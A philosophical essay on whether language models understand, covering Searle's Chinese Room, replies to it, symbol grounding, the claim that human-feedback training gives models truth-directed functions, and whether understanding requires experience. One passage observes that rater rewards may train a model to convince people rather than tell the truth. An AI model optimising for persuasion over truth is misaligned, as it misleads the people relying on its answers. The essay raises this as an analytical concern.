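Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. Someone gives him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with rules for handing back certain symbols in reply. He can recognise the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call his replies "answers". With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger.

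The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the reasoning in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

"Strong AI" is Searle's name for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. He accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. But he argues that running a program could never be enough for understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anybody wet.

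Some of Searle's critics pointed out that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agreed, and said that he understood stories in English, to a lesser degree in French, still less in German, and not at all in Chinese. But he thought the computer's understanding was "zero," not partial like his understanding of German. To answer him, a graded account of understanding also needs a reason for placing the computer above zero.

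According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and do the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle adds that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

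The rejoinder depends on the assumption that no part of Searle can understand anything that Searle doesn't. The philosopher Jack Copeland doubts this, because parts of our brains solve equations that let us catch a cricket ball, and most of us couldn't solve those equations ourselves. Another philosopher, David Cole, imagines the people outside asking in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would depend on the program and wouldn't give Searle's height or breakfast. So if anyone understands the Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, and his ignorance isn't evidence that no one does. This doesn't show that anyone does, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that following rules could create an understanding unknown to the person following them. The thought experiment therefore shows that the man needn't understand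 Chinese, but leaves open whether anything else in the room does.

### What the man manipulates

Under the manipulability definition, the man does not understand, as Searle also concludes. To understand hamburgers, he would need a representation of hamburgers that he could modify in useful ways, and he has only shapes. Alan Turing had already described a similar case in 1948, a chess program written out in words for a person to follow on paper. Someone who had never heard of chess could follow it and write down "N-KB3" without knowing that this was a move. He couldn't consider what would happen if the bishop were elsewhere, because he would have no representation of a bishop.

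The definition can still conflict with Searle's view of the room as a whole, depending on the rules. If the rules list a reply to every possible message, as in Block's machine, the room contains no representation of restaurants. Schank's script, by contrast, carries information about restaurants, the program uses it for that reason, and the script would be wrong about any restaurant where people pay before they eat. With that script, the room as a whole would have a small representation of restaurants, which it could combine with a new story to get a correct answer.

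The case for a representation is stronger when the rulebook is a language model. Suppose the man did all of a model's multiplications by hand to answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has. If somebody replaced "spider" with "ant" in the numbers on his scratch paper, as Anthropic's researchers did inside a real model, he might write the symbol for six instead of eight. He wouldn't notice any difference, so we can learn very little from his ignorance about whether the numbers represent spiders.

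Searle would reply that the numbers are about spiders only for people who know how to interpret them. The manipulability definition can't settle this alone, because it assumes that the thing being manipulated represents something.

### A map of rattlesnakes and tigers

In NonZero Newsletter's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, published in February 2024, the journalist Robert Wright argues that language models meet Searle's own demand. Searle had written that computers have "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that they follow rules about shapes without any connection to meanings. Wright replies that a language model places words in a semantic space, where position reflects meaning. He illustrates it with a space of two dimensions, the first for how lethal an animal is and the second for its speed:

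- rattlesnake: (8, 3)
- scorpion: (5, 2)
- tiger: (10, 10)

The rattlesnake is about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger. A real model develops thousands of dimensions in training and places "shoe" closer to "boot" than to "tree". Wright compares a word's position to the list of characteristics a person might give when asked what a tiger is.

A reader of Nonzero rightly objected that calling this a map of semantic space is just labelling, and that someone else might label it differently. In the example, (8, 3) describes a rattlesnake only because of the names Wright gave the axes. If he had called them "price" and "sweetness", the same three points, with the same distances between them, could describe three desserts. So something other than their arrangement must make the points about animals.

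Wright anticipates that Searle might ask for a connection between the word "apple" and real apples, and answers that some models can now see. Someone can point a phone at an apple, ask what it is, and get the right answer. But Searle had considered this in 1980, when critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms. He replied that the camera would only send the man more symbols, and that the man wouldn't know where they came from. This reply again proves more about the man than about the robot. But it does show that adding a camera doesn't explain how an internal state comes to be about apples, which philosophers and computer scientists call the problem of grounding.

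### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He asked whether one could learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Looking up a word would lead only to more words to look up. He proposed connecting some of the symbols to sensory representations, such as those we use to tell a horse from a cow. Harnad (2024) says in *Language Writ Large* that ChatGPT lacks such direct connections between its words and the things they refer to.

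In 2020, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment about an octopus. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually give itself away, for instance if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, since it has never seen a coconut.

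Language models now often answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, suppose that the castaways never notice the octopus and ask whether its messages would still mean anything. This version separates meaning from performance more clearly than the original, but it also drops the original's testable prediction, so no future success by a language model could count against it.

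### How training could make a state about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière find that researchers use "grounding" in at least five senses. Four connect a representation to other representations: to sensory ones, to other words, to what a conversation partner means, or to entries in a database. Only the fifth, referential grounding, connects a representation to something in the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that this is the relevant kind but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

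They take two conditions for referential grounding from philosophers' theories of representation. The first is that a state carries information about something and that the information is used, as in the definition of representation given earlier. Smoke carries information about fire, but it represents fire only for something that uses it as a sign. The second is that learning or natural selection has given the state the function of carrying that information. Some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it. If one of them fires when there is no edge, that counts as an error only because it has this function.

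A language model can meet the first condition through people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can still talk about it because our words trace back to people who have. On this view, the words of a model trained on human writing trace back to those people too.

The second condition is harder to meet. If a model predicts "cat" and the next word is "dog", it has failed to predict the text, but it hasn't produced a false statement. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training. The model produces several answers to a question, and people rank them, partly by truthfulness. Developers train a second model to predict these rankings, then adjust the first so that the second scores its answers highly. This gives the language model the function of producing true statements, so a false one is a failure by a standard outside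 language. The model needn't succeed often, just as a prey animal that flees from every rustle still represents predators even though it is usually wrong about them.

They suggest more tentatively that prediction alone might be enough in a narrow domain such as Othello. The best way to predict moves is to keep track of the board, so training a network to predict them may also give it the function of representing the board.

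### Borrowed words and pleased raters

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models avoid the grounding problem rather than solve it, because people supplied whatever grounding the models have. The uranium example partly answers this, since a borrowed word can still refer. But a person who learns about uranium from a book has handled other metals, while a text-only model has borrowed every word it uses. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) holds that this need not matter, and that the right patterns of words are enough if they were caused in the right way. The uranium example doesn't establish this, because it shows only that some of a speaker's words can be borrowed.

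Another problem is that raters reward answers they believe, so training may give a model the function of convincing people, which isn't the same as telling the truth. Parents and teachers also correct children according to their own beliefs, but a child can find out for herself that the stove is hot. The problem is smaller when the reward depends on a test that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, such as whether a program runs.

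A direction inside a model has the function of representing the Golden Gate Bridge only if training kept the direction because it helped the model deal with the bridge. This doesn't follow from the model as a whole having the function of making true statements. Experiments that exchange one concept for another show that a model uses a direction now, which makes it likely that training kept the direction for that reason but doesn't show that it did.

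*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not trying to show that models understand anything, and point out that the neurons that represent edges don't understand edges. But grounding supplies what the manipulability definition took for granted, which is that the network's internal states represent something. If their argument works, a network that manipulates its internal state for "spider" is manipulating a representation of spiders, and Searle can't dismiss that state as a mere shape.

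### Whether seeing helps

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that grounding depends on what counts as success in training. They therefore reject the common assumption that a model trained on pictures is better grounded than one trained on text.

| System | What training rewards | Grounded, on their account? |
|---|---|---|
| Text model before human feedback | Predicting the next token | Perhaps in narrow domains, such as games |
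| Text model after human feedback | Answers that people rank as truthful | Yes |
| CLIP, which matches pictures to captions | Correct matches | No |
| Language model inside the SayCan robot | Nothing that the robot does | Not because of the robot |
| Agent in a virtual 3D world | Picking up the object that an instruction names | Yes, for objects in that world |

SayCan's language model turns "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but nobody trained it on whether the robot came back with an apple. The agent in the virtual world looked at unfamiliar objects, received sentences such as "This is a dax", and then got a reward for picking up the dax when told to.

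Their verdict on CLIP seems too harsh. They allow that predicting Othello moves may give a network the function of tracking the board. By the same reasoning, matching millions of photographs to captions may give CLIP the function of tracking dogs, since telling dogs from cats helps it match them. Either both networks have such functions or neither does. The same goes for image generators like DALL-E 2, which they also call a poor candidate.

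The comparison also dates from 2023. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models have since become more multimodal and use tools more often. So a current assistant may have both pictures and a standard of truth in its training.

Pictures provide more information about the world than text does, and access to such information comes in degrees. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does, and a model trained on millions of such lives to predict the next few seconds. This model would have no more direct contact with the world than a text model, because it too would only predict recordings. But the recordings would contain far more information about how the world is arranged and what happens when people act on it. Coelho Mollo and Millière place text models, picture models and this imaginary model on a continuum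 of access to information about the world.

The other half of grounding, having a function, seems closer to all-or-nothing for any single state. But a network can have such states for some subjects and not others, so it may be grounded for board positions and colours but not for smells. Grounding can therefore vary in extent as well as in richness, and a graded account of understanding can include both kinds of variation.

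### What love is

Someone could accept all this and still think that a network understands nothing because it feels nothing. Chen and colleagues quote an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that the girl hasn't had the experiences needed to understand it, even if she knows the word. Similarly, understanding a grieving friend plausibly requires some experience of grief.

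A being without consciousness might also miss some understanding of things other than feelings. You may know that the Sun has 1.3 million times the volume of the Earth, but seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn helps you imagine the difference and grasp it much better. Some philosophers think the conscious experience of imagining is essential to this sort of understanding.

But the peppercorn also helps you answer new questions, such as how many Earths would stretch across the Sun. A person who has seen the two objects side by side can estimate this without any arithmetic, whereas a person who has only memorised that the Sun has 1.3 million times the Earth's volume probably can't. The answer is about 109, the cube root of 1.3 million. A system that drew the two to scale and read off the answer would have the same ability, whether or not it experienced anything. The philosopher James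 Woodward similarly explains the "seeing" in "seeing how things connect" as the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different.

The feeling of understanding is also unreliable. People often feel that they understand something until they try to explain it, for example in an exam. Chen and colleagues mention such mismatches as a reason not to base understanding on this feeling.

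They also suggest that where experience matters, it may be a cause of understanding rather than part of it. Perhaps the only way to build a good internal model of love is to have been in love, but the understanding then consists in the resulting model. This seems right about a widow who understands grief years later, when she isn't feeling any. On this view, whether a language model understands grief depends on the quality of its internal representation, which researchers can test. That representation may be poor, since it is built from other people's descriptions.

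The case that understanding requires experience is strongest for love, grief and the taste of strawberries, and much weaker for multiplication. Experience might therefore be required for some subjects and not others, so a system without feelings could understand arithmetic well and grief only in part. Experience also comes in degrees, but a system that feels nothing has none at all, so anyone who thinks all understanding requires experience will agree with Searle that the system understands nothing.

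### Understanding without feeling

By the manipulability definition, a system could understand a good deal without feeling anything. We can describe how a network adds by rotating angles without mentioning experience, and the description gives us no reason to suppose that the network has any.

Several people deny that understanding can exist without conscious experience. In 1980, Searle mentioned consciousness only in passing, but by 2010 he described the Chinese Room as showing that running a program isn't enough for "consciousness or intentionality" (intentionality means being about something). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the original argument doesn't directly support this change. It also reports that Harnad appears to link understanding with conscious states. The reader of Nonzero who brought up the thermostat went further and called understanding a kind of experience.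 Wright replied that this definition leaves little point in discussing machine understanding. That is a practical reason to choose another definition, but it doesn't show that the reader is wrong about what understanding is.

Whether the definition of understanding requires experience affects what follows morally. Chen and colleagues discuss our obligations to sentient machines in connection with accounts that require experience, and ask whether developers risk creating a system that deserves moral consideration. On such an account, showing that a machine understands would require showing that it has experiences, and no probe or exchange of concepts has done that. On the manipulability definition, those experiments are good evidence of understanding, but they don't show whether the machine feels anything. It would be a mistake to use the weaker definition to conclude that a model understands,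 and then use the stronger one to conclude that it can suffer.

This mistake is easy to make because people sometimes attribute experience to AI systems, and Chen and colleagues report that doing so influences whether they credit the systems with understanding. People can also make the reverse mistake of inferring a lack of feeling from a lack of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for those who separate understanding from consciousness, a robot might have the consciousness of a dog without understanding any language. It would be wrong to hurt a dog even though it would fail every test of rhyme and game theory.
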